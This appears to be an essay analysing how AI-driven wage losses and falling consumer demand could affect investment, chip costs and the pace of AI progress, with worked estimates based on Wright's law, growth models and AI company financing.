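### When lower wages mean less saving

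In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and colleagues found a slower route to decline, in which people save too little. As Imas describes their model, people work when they are young, some of them writing software, and save part of their wages to live on when they are old.

If software starts to last longer, programmers at first earn more because their work keeps its value, and savings and investment rise. But as old code piles up, companies need fewer people to write more. Programmers move to jobs that only humans can do, which pushes down wages there. Young workers then save less, and because their savings pay for the economy's machines, the economy has fewer of them.

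In one simulation, people have a saving propensity of 0.2, and software that used to last only one period starts to keep 70% of its value into the next. National income first rises by 7.8% and later settles 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock falls by 65% and wages by 25%. With a saving propensity of 0.85, people end up permanently better off.

This would threaten AI more directly than a loss of phone buyers would, since chips and chip factories are part of the capital stock. But the result depends on workers' savings being the main source of investment. Each period in the model also lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have a long time to respond.

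Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can continue without workers' savings, a point they call breakaway. Suppose national income is 100 a year. Workers receive 60 and save 5%, or 3, while the owners of machines and AI receive 40 and save 30%, or 12. If maintaining and extending automation costs 14 a year, workers' savings are still needed. If workers' income then falls to 40 and owners' income rises to 60, the owners save 18 and can cover the full cost themselves.

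Edhan and Hellman show that this can happen even if further automation lowers total output. In the example, if income fell to 90 and owners received 55 of it, they would still save 16.5. Breakaway does not last, however, if the cost of continuing rises faster than the owners' savings.

These models leave open whether anyone would want to buy what the extra machines produce. They show that a fall in wages need not deprive AI of funding, and that the outcome depends heavily on what owners do with their income. In *Robots Are Us*, problems arise when owners consume nearly all of it, while in Imas's model they arise when owners neither consume nor invest it.

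### The 2028 scenario and its critics

CitriniResearch's fictional memo combines a fall in spending with a financial crisis. As laid-off office workers spend less, the companies that sold to them protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more staff. The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches most households.

Software companies then default on their loans because their customers have fewer employees or write their own programs. House prices fall in cities with many technology workers, and the stock market drops 38% from its peak. Tax receipts run 12% below forecast just as more people need help. The labour share falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028.

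The memo's scenario probably overstates how much job losses would reduce spending. The memo estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut non-essential consumer spending by 3% to 4%, reasoning that the top 10% of earners do more than half of all consumer spending. If their share is closer to a quarter, as household transaction data suggest, the effect would be considerably smaller.

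The trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply two days later, in which its strategist Frank Flight argued that if AI raises output, some kind of spending must rise too, because the national accounts have to balance. Owners spend or invest their profits, and governments tax them. In his view, AI could cause a lasting slump only if companies adopted it much faster and replaced nearly all workers, while governments did nothing, investment hardly responded and computing power grew without limit.

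The accounting argument doesn't show that demand will stay high, because spending can equal output when both are low. In Imas's model, the accounts balance when output is 37 just as they do when it is 100. CitriniResearch's scenario also breaks no accounting rule, since companies keep buying AI while the economy is growing, and real GDP falls once the recession starts.

The reply's better point is that replacing most office workers would take far more chips than the world has. As companies competed for chips, the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks, which would slow layoffs. The slowdown would come from strong demand for hardware, which would also keep chip makers busy.

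*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky cited it in support of CitriniResearch's scenario. Robert Allen, the economist who named the pause, thinks the United States and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s.

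If so, stagnant wages don't stop technology from getting cheaper. British factories mechanised during the first pause, and most of the fall in chip prices happened during the second. But collapsing wages are different from stagnant ones. British factories could also sell much of their cloth abroad, while the world as a whole has no foreign customers.

### Owners who build data centres

Imas's interest-rate problem arises only if extra investment stops earning a return. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI could prevent this. Today, each additional piece of capital earns less than the last because workers can use only so much of it. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. If machines could do the work without people, adding more would stay useful however many there were. Companies would still have good reasons to borrow, and interest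 rates would stay well above zero.

Patel pointed out in his interview that some very rich people already behave this way. Mark Zuckerberg could take Meta's profits as dividends and spend them, but he would rather the company built data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating will save the most, so even a few of them will own most of the wealth in the long run. Imas replied that rich industrialists have usually ended up spending their money, often on things like libraries that win them admiration. He also said that if returns fell, owners would consume more and invest less.

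Concentrated income could therefore raise demand for computing. Citadel Securities put AI capital expenditure in early 2026 at about $650 billion a year, or 2% of American GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. If the labour share fell by 10 percentage points, $3.2 trillion a year would move from workers to owners. With Imas's propensities to consume, consumption would fall by about $2.2 trillion and saving would rise by the same amount. If a fifth of the extra saving, about $450 billion, went into AI infrastructure, spending on it would rise by about 70%.

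If companies did not invest the other $1.8 trillion, the economy could still shrink, as in Imas's model, while orders for AI chips grew. CitriniResearch describes the same combination in its scenario. So a recession caused by lost wages could happen without a slowdown in AI, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### When savings become chip orders

An owner who saves money does not always pay for something new. If an investor buys Meta shares from another investor, Meta receives nothing.

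| What an owner does with the money | Effect on chip orders |
|---|---|
| Leaves it in a company that builds data centres | Orders rise when the company spends it |
| Buys newly issued shares or bonds from such a company | Orders rise when the company spends it |
| Buys existing shares, land or gold | No direct effect, because the seller now has the money |
| Buys government bonds | Depends on what the government buys |
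| Buys luxury goods and services | Probably small, since the top 1% buy less from innovative firms |

Buying existing shares can still help indirectly if it pushes up the share price, because the company can then raise more money by selling new shares. But while chip factories are full, extra orders mostly raise chip prices, so more savings would take years to turn into more chips.

Companies also order chips only if they expect to earn a return on them. If a data centre costs $100 million, lasts five years and has to earn 15% a year, its owner needs about $30 million a year from it after running costs. A company that builds one at the start of each year has five by the fifth year. It then needs about $149 million a year from them after running costs, which is about one and a half times what it spends on construction each year.

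While its investment is growing, the company needs much less income for each dollar it invests. If it increased its investment by 50% a year, most of its data centres would be new, and the income it needed would be only 78% of that year's investment. Investment can therefore run well ahead of customer demand for several years. When growth stops, the company needs nearly twice as much income for each dollar it invests. If demand hasn't caught up, the company will cut its orders, and lenders who expect this may stop lending earlier.

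Some customers can be other AI companies. A developer might rent a data centre to design better chips, which go into the next data centre. This keeps orders growing as long as investors believe the final result will be valuable. Martin Ford objected that this chain of purchases still needs a final buyer.

Trammell and Patel answer that there don't have to be many final buyers. Someone who wants to build factories on the Moon or live for centuries could use almost unlimited amounts of computing. Their argument is strongest for an economy in which machines can do nearly everything. Before the economy reaches that point, machines would need workers for many tasks, so extra capital would earn less and less, and owners might run out of good investments.

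In Patel's interview, Trammell said he expected this dangerous period to be short, since technology that could replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow very fast. That may be right, but it is a guess about how evenly AI will improve. AI that was only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaced could put many people out of work without creating much new wealth.

Investment can take up a large share of an economy for a long time. China has invested more than 40% of its output in most years since the early 2000s, far above the 15% in Imas's example. But Chinese households also bought more each year, and foreigners bought much of what the new factories made, so China's example doesn't show that companies would keep building if they lost their customers. In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed,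 and orders collapsed when investors lost confidence.

### Job losses so far

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and none of it shows wage losses large enough to test these theories. When Citadel Securities published its reply in February, American unemployment was 4.28% and job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. Most studies that compare jobs with high and low exposure to AI have found no clear difference in employment.

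Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked what those studies can exclude. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent only 4% to 6% of their working hours using generative AI, and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or roughly 0.36 hours for each hour of use. In one of Meng and Chen's main comparisons, the data were consistent with employment falling by as much as 0.39 for each unit of AI time. So employers could have turned all the time saved into job cuts without the study detecting it.

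Even then, the loss would be small compared with the scenarios above. If workers received 60% of national income and lost 2% of their wages, the labour share would fall by about one percentage point, whereas it falls by 55 points in Imas's example.

The clearest signs of harm are among young people. Meng and Chen cite an August 2026 revision of work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which found a 19% employment gap for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs. Tucker found a 12.4% decline among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. But young workers in the same kinds of jobs also fell behind during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed, and in Denmark the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage employees to use AI.

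### Sharing the income

Governments could limit the fall in output by transferring income to people who would spend more of it. In Imas's first version, with a labour share of 5%, output is 52. Transferring 30% of national income from owners to workers would raise the average propensity to consume to 0.445 and output to 72. Returning output to 100 would take a transfer of about 52% of national income. New products or more investment would reduce the transfer needed. The model leaves out how the taxes would affect what companies build.

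Imas prefers to give people a share of the capital itself. A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) could hold shares and pay dividends to every citizen, as the Alaska Permanent Fund already does. He would not let people sell their stakes, because some would lose them through need, fraud or bad decisions and then have no income. Such a fund could help in both situations he describes, since it would give people money to spend and keep money invested.

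According to Trammell, 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, so without a policy of this kind many households would receive nothing directly from rising profits. Cash payments would work sooner, because a new fund might take years to pay much. But Imas worries that people living on government payments would depend on whoever was in power.

The method of payment also affects chip orders. With Imas's propensities to consume, moving $100 from an owner to a worker raises consumption by $70 and cuts saving by $70. If the owner would have left that $70 idle, the transfer adds to total demand, including demand for phones and computers. If the money would have gone into a data centre, the transfer may reduce orders for AI chips. Trammell suggested that the government could tax consumption, use the money to buy shares and give them to everyone, which would take less money away from investment.

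How much AI income a country can redistribute depends on where the owners of AI companies live. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models countries that own AI companies and countries that pay foreign ones. It assumes that all saving becomes investment, so it cannot produce the slump in Imas's model, but it does track who receives the income. In the simulated country that hosts the AI companies, a wealth tax reduces wealth inequality far more than an income tax combined with a basic income.

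A country that imports its AI pays part of its income to foreign owners. Wossnig assumes that their licence fees equal about an eighth of the country's output, and finds that a tax on its own residents' wealth can't reach this money. The government would have to tax the AI revenue where companies earn it or tax the payments as they leave the country. If it did neither, its households might buy fewer phones and computers even while owners in another country ordered more AI chips.

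## How much a fall in consumer demand would slow AI progress

A fall in consumer demand could raise the cost of AI chips even if AI companies kept ordering them. How much that would slow AI progress depends on how much of the progress comes from cheaper chips.

### Where AI progress comes from

AI companies get better models by spending more on compute, buying chips that do more work per dollar, and finding algorithms that need less compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training the most advanced language models grows 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Together these would multiply training compute by 5.2 a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly. The 49% annual gain in chip performance per dollar is higher than older estimates of 25% to 30%. It is an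 average across the dollars spent, and much of that spending moved to Blackwell chips after mid-2024.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. On this scale GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 1.60 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 2.65. The researchers then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and different amounts of compute, so compute explains the differences in capability. This gave them a formula:

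capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + algorithmic quality

Algorithmic quality rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A company would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)) to gain that much from compute alone. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year.

Putting Epoch AI's growth rates into the same formula divides progress into three parts:

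| Source | Growth per year | Capability gained per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending on compute | 3.5× | 0.21 | 37% |
| Cheaper compute | 1.49× | 0.07 | 12% |
| Better algorithms | 6× | 0.30 | 52% |

The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues measured for the most capable models. But the formula depends heavily on the LLaMA families, and their estimates of algorithmic progress range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold, using the price of running models instead of the compute used to train them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

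Cheaper compute accounts for 15% of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year and 10% if they improve tenfold. In either case, most progress would continue even if a fall in consumer demand stopped chips from getting cheaper, unless better algorithms also depend on cheap chips.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, released three years earlier, took about 2 × 10^25, so those Claude models used at most about five times as much compute. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, they would have used 125 times as much.

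According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also credited better algorithms with much of the recent gain, and said that models can perform better with the same compute or less. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of the year's models, so the largest ones may have used more compute.

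### Algorithms need compute too

Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing even though many of its training runs are small. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Much of it pays for experiments. Anthropic's 2025 compute spending included $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

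Researchers disagree about how closely algorithmic progress follows compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If compute falls by 10% and labour stays the same, algorithms improve about 5% more slowly. Human researchers and AI programming tools both count as labour, so better AI could make up for some of the missing compute.

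*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes a tighter link between compute and progress, with compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic research. In its model, ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires steadily growing compute. Halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. These assumptions rule out the possibility that AI systems could keep improving their own algorithms on a fixed amount of compute.

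Some algorithms also work better in large training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, which most current language models use, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a small run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. A company with less compute would therefore gain less from the same algorithm. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this effect is probably small, based on his guess about how AI companies measure their algorithmic progress. Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress also comes from better data, which companies can produce without larger training runs.

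### How a fall in output changes the cost of chips

The calculations from here on are original illustrations, not published forecasts. They start from Wright's law with a time trend, which gives a simple rule for the speed at which costs fall:

rate of cost decline = time trend + b × growth rate of cumulative production

Suppose chip output grows by 50% a year, which is a continuous rate of ln 1.5, or 0.405, and b is 0.32 (a 20% learning rate). Without a time trend, the cost falls at a continuous rate of 0.32 × 0.405 = 0.13, or about 12% a year.

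If volume caused only half of this decline, as in the Second World War production records, the true b is 0.16 and the time trend is 0.065. The cost still falls by 12% a year if output grows as before, but a loss of sales affects it half as much.

If output is 30% lower for one year and then returns to its old path, the cost at the end of that year is 3.4% higher than it would have been. Five years after the drop began, it is only 0.6% higher, because production keeps growing and the missing units soon become a small share of the total produced.

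If output instead stays 30% below its old path but keeps growing by 50% a year, the gap widens to 8% after three years and 10% after five. It eventually settles at:

0.7^(−0.32) = 1.12

The cost is then 12% higher than it would have been, but it falls at the same rate. Cumulative production reaches each level ln(1/0.7)/ln(1.5) = 0.88 years late, so buyers wait about eleven months longer for each price. If volume caused only half of the measured learning, the cost is about 6% higher and the delay is about five months.

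A lasting fall in output growth does more damage because it slows the decline in cost instead of delaying it. In a model without a time trend, if output grew by 30% a year instead of 50%, the cost would eventually fall by 8% a year instead of 12%. After ten years, chips would cost 39% more than they would have at 50% growth. Even if growth then returned to 50%, the gap would still widen to 58%, because annual output would remain 76% below its old path.

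A fall in consumer demand alone seems unlikely to slow growth for ten years, because consumers buy a smaller share of advanced chips every year. Growth would slow for that long only if AI companies also ordered less.

### From a higher cost to weeks of AI progress

Chip makers' output would fall by roughly 30% if households stopped buying phones, computers and games consoles and AI companies used none of the freed factory capacity. Smartphones bring in 21% of TSMC's revenue, and processors for personal computers add to that.

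If chips cost 12% more and AI companies spend the same amount, they get 1/1.12 as much compute, or about 11% less. To convert this into time, it helps to combine the three sources of progress into one growth rate. Each year, spending multiplies compute by 3.5, cheaper chips multiply it by 1.49, and better algorithms make it go six times as far. The product is about 31. The delay is the time this growth takes to make up for the lost compute:

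ln(1.12) / ln(31) = 0.033 years, or 1.7 weeks

This assumes that algorithms improve just as fast with less compute. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, then all AI progress follows the growth of compute, which is 5.2-fold a year:

ln(1.12) / ln(5.2) = 0.069 years, or 3.6 weeks

So an eleven-month delay in chip cost declines would delay AI progress by two to four weeks, because progress also comes from larger budgets and better algorithms, which quickly make up for the lost compute.

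Under Tadepalli's model, the loss keeps growing because research with 11% less compute runs about 5% more slowly every year. That delays progress by about another 1.4 weeks per year, or 14 weeks over ten years. This assumes the slowdown is permanent, whereas *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies that progress returns to its old speed once compute is growing at its old rate again.

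Chip makers could also absorb part of the cost increase by accepting lower profit margins. Nvidia's production costs are only about a quarter of its prices. If Nvidia kept the same dollar profit on each chip, a 12% increase in its costs would raise its prices by about 3% and delay AI progress by less than a week. Prices would rise by the full 12% only if Nvidia kept the same percentage margin.

The number of weeks lost also depends on how fast AI is improving. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, found most informative. *Interpreting a recent acceleration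 in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the errors OpenAI's models make when predicting unseen code have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If AI progress has sped up, the same loss of compute would delay it by less time, so the estimates above would be too high.

A cost increase would delay AI progress for longer if spending grew more slowly. If AI companies stopped increasing their spending, compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, or 1.49-fold a year. Recovering from a 12% cost increase would then take about 15 weeks if algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute.

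### Changing the assumptions

Other inputs give the following delays. The shorter delay in each row applies if algorithms improve independently of compute, and the longer one applies if their improvement depends entirely on compute.

| Case | Increase in unit cost | Delay in AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Output 30% lower, learning rate 20% | 12% | 1.7 to 3.6 weeks |
| Same, but volume causes only half the learning | 6% | 0.9 to 1.8 weeks |
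| Same, but the learning rate is 30% | 20% | 2.8 to 5.8 weeks |
| Consumers cut their purchases by half, so output is 15% lower | 5% | 0.8 to 1.6 weeks |
| Consumers buy half of all output and stop buying | 25% | 3.4 to 7.0 weeks |
| Output grows 30% a year instead of 50% for ten years | 39% | 5.0 to 10.3 weeks |

Consumers bought about half of TSMC's output by revenue as recently as 2020, so the fifth row roughly shows how much more a consumer slump would have mattered before the AI boom. Even then, it would have delayed AI progress by only weeks.

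The cost gap depends mainly on how far output falls below its old path, so the growth rate of output has little effect on it. The growth rate does affect how long buyers wait for a given price. If the output that chip makers learn from grew by only 11% a year, which is Hutcheson's estimate for chip sales after adjusting for price increases, volume would explain only a small part of the yearly fall in costs. Something else, such as research, would explain the rest.

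While chip factories are full, a fall in consumer demand could even speed up AI progress, because AI companies would take the capacity that phone makers gave up. If phone orders halved, AI companies could get roughly 15% more chips, which would add two to four weeks of progress for as long as the shortage lasts.

### When AI companies have less to spend

Households also affect AI through the budgets of the companies that buy the chips. Cutting those budgets by a given percentage would slow AI progress much more than the same percentage fall in chip output, because it would directly reduce how much compute the companies can buy instead of making compute slightly more expensive.

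Suppose AI companies buy 70% of advanced chips and spend 30% less than they would have. At the old price, they would get 70% as many chips. Total output also falls by 21%, which eventually raises the unit cost by about 8%. They end up with 0.70/1.08, or 65%, of the compute they would have had, and AI progress falls 6.5 to 13.6 weeks behind. This delay is nearly four times as long as it would be if households stopped buying chips.

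By the same formula, cutting AI spending by only about 9% would slow AI progress as much as losing the whole consumer market. A moderate recession could easily cut investment by that much, while only a very large shock would make consumers stop buying phones and computers. A 10% increase in AI spending would offset the loss of all consumer demand, and the income that owners gain from automation could pay for a much larger increase.

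The largest cloud companies have little room to absorb a fall in profits without borrowing or cutting AI spending. Their capital expenditure reached $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and on its existing trend would be $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It now uses most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose a company earns $100 billion and spends $80 billion on data centres. If its advertising business shrinks and its profits fall by 30%, it has to borrow $10 billion or cut its spending by an eighth.

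AI developers rely on both customers and investors for money. In 2025 Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and spent $9.7 billion. It kept about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that served its customers, so losing a fifth of its revenue would have left it with $0.36 billion less for everything else. If Anthropic had taken all of this out of research compute, its research compute budget would have fallen by 9%. Investors could have replaced the money, but they might also have invested less if revenue fell.

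Anthropic's financing in 2026 shows how much expected revenue matters. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that outside companies raised to buy chips and build data centres for Anthropic. Anthropic's future payments will repay the lenders, and most of these deals predate the surge in its revenue. The equipment maker Broadcom agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on $24 billion of this debt and 8.5% on another $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not cover.

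A moderate loss of confidence would therefore not stop construction. If lenders wanted 8.5% on the $24 billion too, the interest would rise by $660 million a year, less than 2% of what Anthropic now spends annually on compute. The danger is that lenders would refuse to lend at any interest rate, or that Broadcom and Google, which backs the data-centre loans, would stop providing guarantees. A recession would also hurt both suppliers' sales to other customers.

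A slump that stopped AI spending from growing would slow AI progress far more than the one-off cuts above. Capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies is growing by about 70% a year, and performance per dollar is improving 1.49-fold a year. Together these make new compute grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measures from chip sales. If spending went flat, new compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year.

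Progress would slow gradually, because companies would keep adding chips to those they already had and the total compute in use would still rise for years. Ignoring worn-out chips, the total would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, down from 2.5-fold a year. If training compute eventually grew only 1.49-fold a year, AI would improve at 64% of its present speed if algorithms kept improving at their current pace, and at 24% if algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute.

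The leading developers have some protection for now from slower growth in the world's AI compute, because they can outbid other users for a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. In its example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and grow a third faster than everyone else. Within five years they would use about 80%. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

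AI spending may also slow even if consumer demand doesn't fall. Once the leading developers have taken most of the world's compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require spending to more than double annually from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. So if AI progress slowed in 2029, the timing alone wouldn't show that lost wages were the cause.

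### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The cost equation assumes that costs fall smoothly and that chip makers always build the next generation of chips. But if chip makers don't expect enough sales from a new factory, they won't build it, and the slowdown will be much larger than the equation implies.

AI chips improve in jumps. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell. If a slump led chip makers to cancel a generation that would have doubled performance per dollar, AI companies would have half as much compute for the same money. This would delay AI progress by ln(2)/ln(31) to ln(2)/ln(5.2) years, or 10 to 22 weeks, about six times as long as in the main example. If chip makers built the missing generation two years late, AI companies would make up most of the delay, though the following generation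 would also start late.

AI companies could prevent a cancellation by paying more or ordering in advance, so losing phone buyers is most dangerous when AI companies are also short of money. A recession could cause both the drop in phone sales and the shortage of money.

The equation also leaves out research budgets, which will probably stop growing if sales do. Each new generation of chips costs more to develop than the last, so a flat budget may pay for slower and slower progress. If so, flat spending on AI would slow chip improvement as well as reduce the number of chips companies buy.

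As a rough calculation, suppose research at chip makers falls by a fifth, about the share of TSMC's revenue that comes from phones, and performance per dollar improves a fifth more slowly as a result. It would then grow by 38% a year instead of 49%, and AI would fall another 1.2 to 2.5 weeks behind every year, or 12 to 25 weeks over ten years. If the lost sales reduced only learning, and not research, the total delay would be 1.7 to 3.6 weeks. The fall in research could easily be smaller, because Nvidia, which designs the chips that matter most for AI, gets only about 7% of its revenue from outside data centres.

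A new chip manufacturing process takes five to seven years from its start to reach high-volume production, so a cut to research in 2027 might not affect the chips on sale until the early 2030s. Chip companies have also raised their research budgets sharply since 2023, and most of the results have yet to reach the market. Chips could therefore keep improving for several years after sales began to fall, even if the cut later turned out to be serious.
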